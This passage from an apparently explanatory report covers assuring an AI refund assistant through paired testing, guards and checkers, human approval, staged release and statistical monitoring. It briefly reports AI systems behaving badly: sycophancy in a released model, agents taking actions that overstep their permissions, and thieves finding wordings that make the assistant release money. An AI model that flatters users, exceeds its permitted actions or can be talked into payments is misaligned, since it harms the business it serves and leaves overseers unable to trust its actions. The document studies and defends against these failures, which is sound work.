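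### Cheaper comparisons

In a paired comparison, both versions handle the same requests. The tester counts the requests only the new version gets wrong and those only the old version gets wrong. If the update made no overall difference, the two counts should be about equal. Requests that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the comparison, which removes much of the chance variation.

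The saving depends on how often both versions fail on the same request. In each row below, the update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Requests that only the new version gets wrong | Requests that only the old version gets wrong | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | None | about 7,900 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | about 15,700 |
| 0.20% | 0.10% | about 23,500 |

In the last row, the two versions have no failures in common, and pairing saves nothing. An erratic assistant will be closer to this case, so the tester should first run the old version twice to learn how often its results differ between runs.

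Pairing also reduces the work of marking. If the two versions make different decisions on 2% of 7,900 requests, someone has to examine only those 158, whereas two separate tests with 7,900 requests each would require marking 15,800 decisions. Pairing won't reveal payments that both versions get wrong, but the update did not cause those errors.

Testers can also get by with fewer cases if they choose ones where failures are common or where the edit is likely to matter. If the assistant fails on 5% of a difficult group of cases and an update doubles this to 10%, about 430 cases per version will reveal the change. To test a new sentence about sale items, the tester would pick sale items, items that a careless reader might mistake for sale items, and goods from an order that contained both.

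Targeted cases find only the problems that someone thought to look for. Anthropic's instruction about length made programming performance worse, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The suite should therefore also include a random selection of other requests. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the tests continuously, not just at each release, because a provider can change its model without telling anyone.

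Each version should be compared with the last fully assessed version as well as with its immediate predecessor. If ten updates in a row each raise the failure rate by 10%, no comparison of consecutive versions is likely to detect the increase, but the final rate will be 2.6 times the original.

### When evidence can be carried over

Picardi and colleagues, who also developed AMLAS, propose transfer assurance as a way to avoid rebuilding the whole safety case each time someone retrains a model. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a network fixed and retrain the rest. When something changes, people who understand the safety case work out which parts of it the change affects. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. If the model needs retraining, they choose a method that changes as little as possible and repeat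 only the relevant parts of AMLAS.

Transfer assurance requires the supposedly unaffected parts of the new version to really be unaffected, but it does not require the new version to be better. It is hard to show that parts of a neural network are unaffected, as the researchers' warning about small changes in data implies. They present transfer assurance as a concept with open problems, not a proven method.

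The same reasoning is much safer for conventional code. The proof that refunds for an order never exceed the price paid does not depend on the model, so it remains valid if the supplier replaces the model. A buyer who cannot see inside the model can still reuse this kind of evidence.

Evidence about a guard, a separate check that stops wrong outputs before they do harm, may not carry over so easily. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a machine-learned driver and a separate monitor that could apply the brakes. They recorded drives at several stages of the driver's training, then replayed the crashes with the monitor active to measure what share of them it prevented. Further training could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the driver's remaining mistakes were of kinds the monitor could not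 handle. The driver could even become safer while the car as a whole became more dangerous. The simulated car was primitive, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

The refund assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the old model attempts 10 wrong payments per 1,000 requests and a guard stops 90% of them, so 1 gets through. A better model attempts only 5, but they are subtler, so the guard stops 70% and 1.5 get through. If the retailer assumed that the guard would still stop 90%, it would expect 0.5.

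**A Bayesian rule for improved versions.** *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to software that has changed. Its key assumption, unconditional improvement, is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability φ, no matter how safe the old one really was. As the old version runs longer without failure, the lowest confidence in the new version that fits the assessor's beliefs approaches the value given by the earlier formula for a single version. In this use of the formula, φ replaces c, the initial belief that the assistant met its goal, and n counts only the new version's successes.

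Suppose the retailer was only 50% confident that the original assistant had met its goal of 1 in 10,000, but is 90% confident that the change did no harm. If the old version had a long enough clean record, the retailer would need about 830 new requests instead of 3,270.

The assumption is reasonable if the new version only adds an independent check that can block payments, because every wrong payment that gets past the new version would also have got past the old one. Even then, φ is below 100%, because the analysis may contain a mistake. A higher average score does not justify the assumption for a new model, which may fail on requests that the old one handled correctly.

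Someone might instead know only that systems like the new one are usually safer than systems like the old one. Under this weaker assumption, a good record for the old system can eventually reduce confidence in its replacement. In one example, confidence began to fall after the old system had handled about 500 million cases without failure. The new kind of system may usually be safer only because the old kind is usually mediocre. As evidence grows that this old system was exceptional, there is less reason to expect its replacement to match it.

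The calculation also assumes a very long record with no failures. An assistant that fails on 1 request in 10,000 makes about one wrong payment a month, so the retailer will never have such a record for ordinary errors. It might have one for payments of several thousand pounds.

Old evidence can be worth little even when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, and assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

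All of these methods need good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The retailer's log should at least distinguish wrong payments from wrong refusals and record which configuration handled each request.

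### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem with software that its makers want to keep improving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer releases it. Manufacturers can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan to obtain approval for specified changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

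A plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The manufacturer can release a change without another submission if the plan covers it and it passes its tests, while changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

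The retailer could put a similar plan in its contract. For example, the plan might let the supplier correct the wording of instructions if a paired comparison on the retailer's own cases shows that the new version causes no wrong payment that the old one avoided. A new payment tool or a different model would need the retailer's approval. Such a plan is useful only for changes that people can foresee, and the supplier cannot keep to it if the model's provider makes changes without telling anyone.

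### Fixing the model version

One defence is to fix the model version. Some providers let customers request a dated version instead of a name that always refers to the newest one. The retailer's test results then stay relevant for longer, and the supplier can test a new model before switching to it.

A dated model version does not keep everything constant. The routing fault at Anthropic affected requests for a model whose name stayed the same. If the supplier built the assistant on a provider's finished product, as a user of Claude Code does, the provider can also change the instructions and settings.

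Keeping the same model version also has drawbacks. The retailer goes without improvements, and a thief who has found a wording that releases money can keep using it until someone adds a check outside the model. Badagi and colleagues note that providers retire old models on schedules the developer doesn't control. A retailer that hasn't tested a successor by the retirement date must choose between an untested model and no assistant.

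For an application that sends money, staying on a fixed version is usually still the better choice, because a change at a known time is easier to test than an unannounced one. The retailer should ask how much notice the provider gives and begin testing the successor well before the deadline. If the supplier runs a model with published weights on its own servers, no provider can withdraw it, but the supplier has to maintain those servers and may have fewer models to choose from.

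### Keeping, repeating or discarding evidence

When something changes, the retailer can decide what to do with its evidence in four steps.

1. **Find out exactly what changed.** Compare the installed configuration with the dated list in the claim. If the provider will not say what it has altered, treat the model as new.
2. **Keep evidence that does not depend on the changed part.** A proof about the payment code survives a new model, but not a new program that also sends refunds.
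3. **Repeat tests that the change could affect.** After an edit to the instructions, rerun all 2,995 stored requests, because the edit may have effects far from its target. The old decisions have already been checked, so someone needs to mark only the new ones that differ.
4. **Discard results if nobody can explain why they should still apply.** A failure rate measured on one model is not a failure rate for another.

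| Change | Keep | Repeat | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code check that can only block payments | Measured rate of wrong payments | Tests of the payment code and of wrongly refused requests | Nothing |
| One new sentence in the instructions | Proofs and tests of conventional code | All stored requests, plus targeted cases | Results for any group that gets worse |
| A new model | Proofs and tests of conventional code | Tests of every guard | All failure rates measured with the old model |
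| A tool that issues vouchers | Proof of the limit on refunds | All stored requests, plus new cases with vouchers | Any claim about the total the assistant can give away |

Even if the change is sensible, it may go wrong when someone carries it out, as Anthropic's plan to clear old reasoning did. The assurance-case templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore have separate claims for the choice of a change and its correct implementation, and a third for the process and tools for making changes. The retailer should run its tests on the version that customers will use, because a test of the supplier's own copy may miss an installation mistake.

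Until the tests are finished, the retailer can keep using the old version or have clerks approve the payments. Even if it has to discard every measured failure rate, it still has its test cases, their correct answers and a list of past failures, so the second assessment should take less work than the first.

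## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

Evidence about the refund assistant loses so much value with each new model because nearly every decision depends on the model. The retailer can reduce that dependence by having other parts of the system stop most wrong decisions before they become payments. It can then rely on the system while still expecting the model to make mistakes.

### Trusting the model or trusting what surrounds it

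*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two perspectives. People who take the "trustworthy" perspective try to justify trust in the model itself by improving it and gathering evidence about it. Those who take the "dependability" perspective assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and surround it with guards, some of them simple enough for engineers to assure by conventional methods.

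Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical part behaves. Nobody has that for a large model, but a programmer can have it for ten lines of code that compare a refund with a price. Layers also reduce the amount of testing needed. If two layers fail independently, about 300 failure-free tests of each can support a combined failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Supporting the same rate by testing the whole system would take about 30,000 such tests.

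There are also good reasons to improve the model itself. A guard stops only the failures that someone thought to describe, whereas a better model may make fewer mistakes of every kind, including those nobody has listed. A guard also doesn't make the model more capable. If the assistant were wrong about half of all refunds, even a perfect guard would leave clerks with half the work. Some guards also need a model themselves. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them first, which is difficult without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this last point and treat the two perspectives as ends of a continuum.

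In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that as systems contain more AI, attention moves from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They consider this the opposite of what is needed. They believe that further training and better instructions will always leave a huge number of individually rare defects in a language model. They welcome better models but think an application built around one cannot be dependable without external checks.

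This is a two-page position paper with no experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a checker that uses AI should be different in kind from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable, which is a demanding standard. They also admit that for agents doing general office work, it is hard to specify a correct result, let alone check for one.

The refund assistant needs guards on amounts and recipients, and a good model to judge whether the rules exclude a purchase. The retailer should also check which of these a supplier is offering, because "Never refund more than £50" in the standing instructions works only if the model follows it, whereas the same limit in the payment function applies whatever the model outputs.

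### Fixed limits on actions

The simplest guard is a limit that the model cannot change. Bloomfield and Rushby give the geofence as one example, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area however its main software behaves. The payment code's proved limit on refunds per order is another such guard.

A limit can also make other parts of the claim easier to support. If the code lets the assistant pay at most £50 per request and sends larger refunds to a clerk, the assistant cannot break the claim's limit of £200 per request. Up to 29 wrong payments by the assistant would total at most £1,450, within the overall limit of £1,500. The retailer then has to test only the failure rate for the assistant's own payments, although clerks' mistakes on larger refunds still count towards the claim.

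The cap means more work for clerks. If 30% of refunds exceed £50, they still handle 3,000 requests a month. The cap also does not reduce the number of wrong payments.

A limit on total daily payments offers only partial protection, because it has to leave room for normal business. If genuine refunds come to about £8,000 a day and the limit is £10,000, a fault could waste £2,000 on an average day before the code stopped it, which is more than the claim allows for the whole three months. The limit protects the retailer from disastrous losses, but it will not reveal small losses that add up over time.

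### Doer, checker and fallback

Self-driving cars need guards that react to circumstances. In the arrangement that Salako and Muhammad describe, a channel called the doer uses machine learning to interpret data from cameras and other sensors, predict how other road users will move, and propose what the car should do. A second channel, the checker, examines the doer's intermediate and final outputs. A selector then accepts the proposal, rejects it, or hands control to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping it safely.

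The fallback doesn't have to drive well, so it can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar design, called Simplex, in which a learned controller runs the system until a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and a verified controller takes over.

For a broken kettle, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The assistant, as the doer, proposes a refund of £32 to the card that paid for the order. It has no power to send the money.
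2. The checker examines the proposal. Ordinary code compares the amount, the card and the dates with the order record. A second language model reads the customer's message and the refund rules, but not the first model's reasoning, and decides whether the rules exclude the purchase.
3. If every check passes, the payment code sends the money.
4. Otherwise the fallback holds the payment, tells the customer that a person will reply within a day, and puts the case in a clerk's queue.

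The payment code should treat silence as a refusal. If the checker crashes or takes too long, no money should leave.

A checker can also look at more than the proposed action. The assurance templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the refund system, an environmental guard might route messages written in French to a clerk, and a health guard might stop all payments when the order system returns old data.

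Testers need to know how often the checker misses an error and how often it raises a false alarm. In a car, false alarms are hard to count. Salako and Muhammad explain that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. False alarms are easier to count with refunds, because a clerk can decide a held case afresh and see whether the checker was right to stop it.

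### When the agent and its guard fail together

Suppose the assistant makes a wrong decision on 1 request in 100, and the guard misses 1 wrong decision in 100. If the two fail independently, the rate of wrong payments is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

That is ten times better than the claim requires. Now suppose that 5% of the assistant's errors come from a faulty copy of the refund rules, which says that clearance items are refundable. The guard reads the same copy, so it approves all of these payments. It still catches 99% of the other errors, and the rate becomes

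0.01 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,700

When one fault defeats several protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Even if such faults are a small share of all faults, they can account for most of the probability that the protections fail together.

| Share of the assistant's errors that the guard shares | Rate of wrong payments | Wrong payments a month |
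|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 5% | about 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 10% | about 1 in 920 | 11 |

The claim becomes false when the share reaches about 9%. Improving the guard in other ways hardly helps. With a 5% share, catching every other error would only improve the rate from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,000, while correcting the rules would improve it to better than 1 in 10,000.

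A supplier that multiplies two failure rates has to justify assuming that the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate independence, because tests can only detect its absence. The retailer can still look for shared causes of failure.

A team can begin by listing everything the assistant and the guard both use, such as the rules, the order records, the model's provider and the person who wrote the instructions. It can then plant a fault in each shared source. For example, a tester could add a false sentence about clearance items to a test copy of the rules. If the assistant approves a refund because of that sentence and the guard lets it through, the two failures have a common cause. One remedy is to have a second person write the guard's rules directly from the original policy.

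The retailer can also count joint failures by running the assistant without the guard on about 10,000 past requests that staff have decided correctly, then giving the guard the resulting errors, which should number about 100. An independent guard would miss about one of them, while a guard with a 5% common cause would miss about six. Because this tests the guard on the kind of errors it has to catch, the calculation doesn't need to assume independence. If the guard caught all 100, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3%. With the assistant's error rate at 1 in 100, that implies at most about 1 wrong payment in 3,400. The result could stop applying as soon as someone introduces a new mistake into a shared copy of the rules.

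Using several different checkers helps, but they can miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the planted errors may not resemble those in real papers. But a refund checker could similarly fail to notice that an order record lacked the note that the shop had already refunded the item. Ordinary code could help by looking up earlier payments for every order, whether or not anything seemed to be missing.

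### Where guards fall short

A guard needs a safe action to switch to, and sometimes there isn't one. Stopping a car is usually safer than continuing, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. In a hospital, withholding a drug may do as much harm as giving the wrong one. The refund assistant's guard can hold a payment for a day with little harm to the customer, but holding every large refund in the week before Christmas would leave many people short of money.

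A checker can also need the same judgement as the model. To decide whether a photograph shows an item damaged in the post or dropped by the customer, a second model has to solve the same problem that the first may have got wrong. If it is no better at this than the first, disagreement between them shows only that the case is difficult, which is still a good reason to send it to a clerk, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the payment is right.

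False alarms are probably the most common reason people abandon a guard that works. Of 10,000 requests a month, the assistant gets 9,900 right and 100 wrong. A guard that catches 99 of the errors but also stops 2% of the correct decisions will raise 297 alarms, 198 of them false. Clerks will see that two out of three held payments were fine, and customers will complain about the delays. A manager may then loosen the guard or switch it off. Without the guard, the assistant would use up its three-month allowance of wrong payments in nine days.

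The retailer should therefore set a limit on false alarms as well as on misses. It should also decide in advance who may switch the guard off and what happens to payments while it is off. Some alarms could lead to a milder step than a hold. For example, if only a photograph is missing, the software could ask the customer for one.

### Actions that staff can undo

If the retailer cannot prevent an error, it may be able to reverse it. The payment code could wait two days before sending the money, and each night another program could compare the pending payments with the warehouse's record of returned goods. This check uses information the assistant never saw, so it might catch a refund for a kettle that the customer never sent back, but it would not catch a refund for a clearance kettle that did come back, because the warehouse would have a record of the return.

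Delaying a refund helps only if someone finds the error before the delay ends. Overpaid customers seldom report the mistake, so without an active check the delay would only make every refund slower. Cancelling the payment also breaks a promise if the assistant has already written "Your refund is approved". The assistant should first say that the shop has received the request, and confirm the refund only when the money leaves.

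### Approval by a person

Many suppliers offer human approval as the final safeguard. If the assistant gets 1 request in 100 wrong and the retailer tolerates fewer than 1 error in 1,000, a clerk who reviews every payment must catch more than 90% of the errors. Research on other tasks gives some idea of whether reviewers can catch that many.

Human review of outputs helps limit harm. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. These are good results,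 but both fall short of 90%, and the second rests on a single passage.

People do much worse when a wrong recommendation influences their judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated, and they were wrong far more often than a good refund assistant would be, so these figures cannot predict how clerks would do. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another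 simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help. The same review says that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

Two 2026 experiments tested people supervising agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong in an easily overlooked way. Participants often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. A clerk might similarly confirm that the amount looks reasonable without opening the order record.

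The other experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), compared approval prompts with permission rules written beforehand. When the software asked people to approve actions as they arose, they allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went too far (40%). In the first 94 valid responses, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did, although the uncertainty was large, from about 10 to 40 points. The retailer should not assume that a limit is good just because someone wrote it in advance.

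If clerks were equally lenient and approved 40% of the 99 wrong decisions the guard stops each month, they would release about 40 wrong payments, four times the limit. Clerks who know the refund rules would probably approve fewer, but the retailer needs to measure how many they approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone and should supervise it while it works. However, it is difficult to show them more of its work in a way that improves their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps still missed small errors with serious effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them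 more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Workload makes all this harder. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 payments a month takes 333 hours, which is full-time work for about two clerks. A single clerk would have less than a minute per payment. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can do, institutions keep approving at the usual rate and the review becomes a formality. It gives no measurements to support this, but the retailer's figures make it plausible. Better models may not help the clerks. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become worse at taking over as self-driving software improves, because they will trust the car more and pay less attention.

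Approval is more promising for a small number of cases that deserve attention, such as refunds above £50, orders with several discounts and payments that the checker has stopped. The clerk could read the customer's message and the order record, then enter a decision before seeing the assistant's. This takes longer, but it prevents the assistant's answer from shaping the clerk's.

Before relying on clerks to catch wrong payments, the retailer can test them with a practice queue that includes known wrong payments. If the queue has 29 of these and the clerks catch them all, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is just under 10%. Clerks who will review every payment should see errors in the queue about as often as in real work, 1 in 100, because more frequent errors would keep them unusually alert. The queue would then contain 2,900 payments and take nearly 100 hours to review.

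## Releasing in stages and monitoring in use

Before release, a practice queue can test the clerks and past requests can test the assistant. These tests cannot show how customers will behave once they know that software decides their refunds, or which wordings thieves will try. Because some evidence can come only from live use, Richard and colleagues treat the decision to use an agent as one its owner has to keep making.

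Service also tests the assessment itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that even a thorough and costly assessment before release may be wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) calculated how much a small doubt matters. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

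0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so refining the original argument hardly helps. Closely monitored use without surprises does reduce the doubt, but someone has to bear the risk in the meantime.

### Stages for the refund assistant

The retailer can keep that risk small by giving the assistant more authority only as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Possible harm | Condition for moving on |
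|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Decides 10,000 live requests while clerks handle them without seeing its decisions | None | At most 4 decisions that would have caused wrong payments |
| 2. Act with approval | Writes to customers and proposes refunds on 2,000 requests, and a clerk approves each payment | Errors that the clerk misses | Clerks catch the planted errors, and the payment code works |
| 3. Pay small refunds | Pays up to £20 on 3,000 requests, and staff check every payment within a week | £600 if 1% of payments are wrong | At most 2 wrong payments |
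| 4. Widen | Pays up to £50 on about 7,000 requests a month, while clerks handle larger refunds | Depends on how soon staff notice a fault | None, but monitoring continues |

Stage 1 provides a lot of evidence with little extra work. A clerk decides every request anyway, so someone needs to examine only the cases where the clerk and the assistant disagree, plus a sample of those where both might be wrong. Four errors in 10,000 requests give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 0.09%, just inside the retailer's limit.

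But in stage 1 the customer corresponds with the clerk. The assistant sees answers to the clerk's questions rather than to its own, and nobody has a reason to try to manipulate it. Stage 2 tests real conversations and real payments, although the clerks may hide some of the assistant's errors by correcting them. Only stage 3 therefore shows how often the assistant fails without supervision under live conditions.

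Small refunds may also be easier to decide than large ones, so the record from stage 3 is weaker evidence once the retailer raises the limit. In the example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, safe driving in winter was likewise weak evidence of safety in summer. The retailer should check larger refunds more heavily at the start of stage 4. If the supplier changes the model between stages, the assistant should go back to stage 1.

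### How long one safe period supports the next

The retailer also needs to decide how long each stage may last. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose "confidence bootstrapping", in which limited confidence justifies a limited period of use and, if nothing goes wrong, that period justifies a longer one.

The simplest version is for systems that might be completely free of a particular dangerous fault. Let P be the assessor's belief, before any use, that the fault is absent. Let k be the length of the next period divided by the length of the safe period so far. The chance of getting through the next period without a mishap is

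[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period. Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden in the next period too. If x is close to 0, past use would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The worst case lies in between. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, it is about x = 0.69, which gives a 94% chance of no mishap.

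| Next period, as a multiple of past safe use | Belief needed beforehand for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The last row shows that a period of safe use adds almost nothing to a forecast for a period 100 times as long, so the assessor has to rely on prior belief. For shorter periods, a weaker prior belief is enough.

Suppose the retailer is 92% confident that the payment code has no fault that could send a refund twice. After 5,000 requests in stages 2 and 3 without a duplicate refund, it can be 95% confident that the next 25,000 requests will not produce one either. At 7,000 requests a month, that covers about three and a half months, just longer than the period of the retailer's claim. If the retailer had skipped stage 3, the 2,000 requests from stage 2 would have covered only about six weeks.

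Growth shortens the period in the same way. With k = 5, one safe year justifies five years of confidence for a fixed fleet of cars, but about 1.45 years for a fleet that grows by the same number of cars each month. Bishop and colleagues also consider a cautious test programme with k = 3, in which one car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, the 13 car-months completed justify another 39, or 4.3 months of driving for the nine cars.

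A single duplicate payment would invalidate this reasoning, because it would prove that the fault exists. The earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), also requires that neither the system nor its use change. The method doesn't suit ordinary wrong payments, since nobody can believe that a language model will never make one. For those, the retailer has to rely on error counts and limits on the money at stake.

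### What to measure

| Signal | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Wrong payments that staff find in audits | There are few of them, and they arrive late |
| Early warning signs | Payments sent before the identity check, or a rise in cases that take many steps | Some never lead to a wrong payment |
| Changes in inputs | More requests about discounted orders | The assistant may handle them well |
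| Guard interventions | Payments that the checker stops | A fall may mean a better assistant or a broken checker |
| Complaints | Customers who say the shop wrongly refused a refund | Overpaid customers rarely complain |

Each count should be reported with the amount of use it covers, because twelve stopped payments are a bad sign in 1,000 requests but a good one in 100,000. Pan, Hong and Xie note that records of AI failures rarely include the amount of use, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

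Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach such measurements to particular claims in an assurance case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as a count of uncertain classifications, give earlier warning. They simulated a car that recognises the cones around roadworks, using a detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests. During the simulated drives, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the share of missed cones in an image exceeded a threshold.

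Confidence in the claim rose gradually while there were no violations and fell at once when one occurred. Herd and colleagues deliberately departed from Bayes' theorem because an ordinary update might let many good results outweigh a violation. Their method responds quickly to violations, but the resulting confidence doesn't mean the same as the 95% in the retailer's calculations. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, whereas a real car and the refund assistant have no such record of correct answers to check against.

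### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm doesn't require known correct answers because it uses only the inputs. It compares recent requests with those from the test period and goes off when they differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose 10% of requests in the test period were complex. In a week with 2,300 requests, the shop would expect 230 complex ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound if the number rose above about 273 or fell below about 187. To detect changes in the wording of messages, the software can train a small classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on messages it has not seen, the wording has changed.

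If 300 complex requests arrive, the alarm sounds even though the claim is still true. Complex requests make up only 13% of the total, and with the failure rates assumed earlier (0.02% for simple requests and 0.5% for complex ones), the overall rate would be 0.082%, which is within the limit. The alarm can also fail to sound when results get worse, for example if customers start sending fake photographs that look just like the old genuine ones.

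A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check some of the new requests, but it does not show that the assistant has failed. A retailer that watches 20 independent measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get about one false alarm a week. Staff will soon ignore the alarms unless the retailer chooses a few measures that matter and sets stricter thresholds.

### Tests that allow repeated checking

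Checking outcomes repeatedly creates a similar problem. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is designed for a single look at the data. If the retailer repeats the test every month on all the data collected so far and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 19% by the tenth check.

A sequential test keeps its error rate however often someone looks. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the retailer can keep a score that starts at 1. For each request that staff have checked, it multiplies the score by

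- 0.002 / 0.001 = 2 if the payment was wrong
- 0.998 / 0.999 ≈ 0.999 if it was not

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. If the true rate is 0.1%, the score on average neither grows nor shrinks, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The retailer can therefore check the score after every request and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Five wrong payments among the first 450 checked requests would trigger the alarm.

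If the rate has doubled, the alarm sounds after about 8,500 checked requests on average. It takes much longer if the rise follows a long good period, because the score will have fallen close to zero. The retailer can restart the score with each new three-month claim. It could also keep the score from falling below 1, which detects a sudden change sooner but will eventually cause a false alarm.

### When nobody reports the outcome

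The shop receives 8,500 requests in less than a month, but it learns the outcomes of only the ones someone checks. If staff audit a random 5% of requests, or 500 a month, the alarm takes about 17 months to go off.

The audit finds an average of 0.5 wrong payments a month at a failure rate of 0.1%, and 1 at a rate of 0.2%. The chance of finding none in a month is 61% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one, so finding none is weak evidence for the lower rate.

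The retailer can find more errors for the same work by auditing risky requests more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests involve discounted orders or customers with several recent refunds, and these contain 8 of the 10 wrong payments. Staff audit 400 of the risky requests and 100 of the other 9,000.

| | Random audit | Risk-weighted audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests audited | 500 | 400 risky, 100 others |
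| Wrong payments found in an average month | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Share of audited requests with a wrong payment | 0.1% | 0.64% |

A separate sequential score for the risky group would need about 1,100 checked requests to detect a doubling from 0.8% to 1.6%, which takes under three months.

The 0.64% is a biased estimate of the overall failure rate because the sample overrepresents risky requests. To correct for this, the retailer counts each wrong payment found among the risky requests as 2.5 (1,000 / 400) and each one found among the ordinary requests as 90 (9,000 / 100). On average, this gives the right total of 10. But a single wrong payment found among the ordinary requests adds 90 to that month's estimate, so the corrected figure varies widely from month to month.

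The weights also reflect past errors. If a new fault causes 20 wrong payments a month among ordinary requests, the random audit will find one a month on average, but the weighted audit will find one only every four or five months. The retailer should therefore keep a reasonable number of purely random audits. It should also record each request's chance of selection, which is needed to correct the estimate.

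### What the log has to record

When staff find an error, they should record in the log what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this matters for a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a proposed action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target. The monitor then makes enough correct decisions to give him 95% confidence that its total failure rate is below a given limit. After the monitor fails once, they ask how many more correct decisions would restore his 95% confidence.

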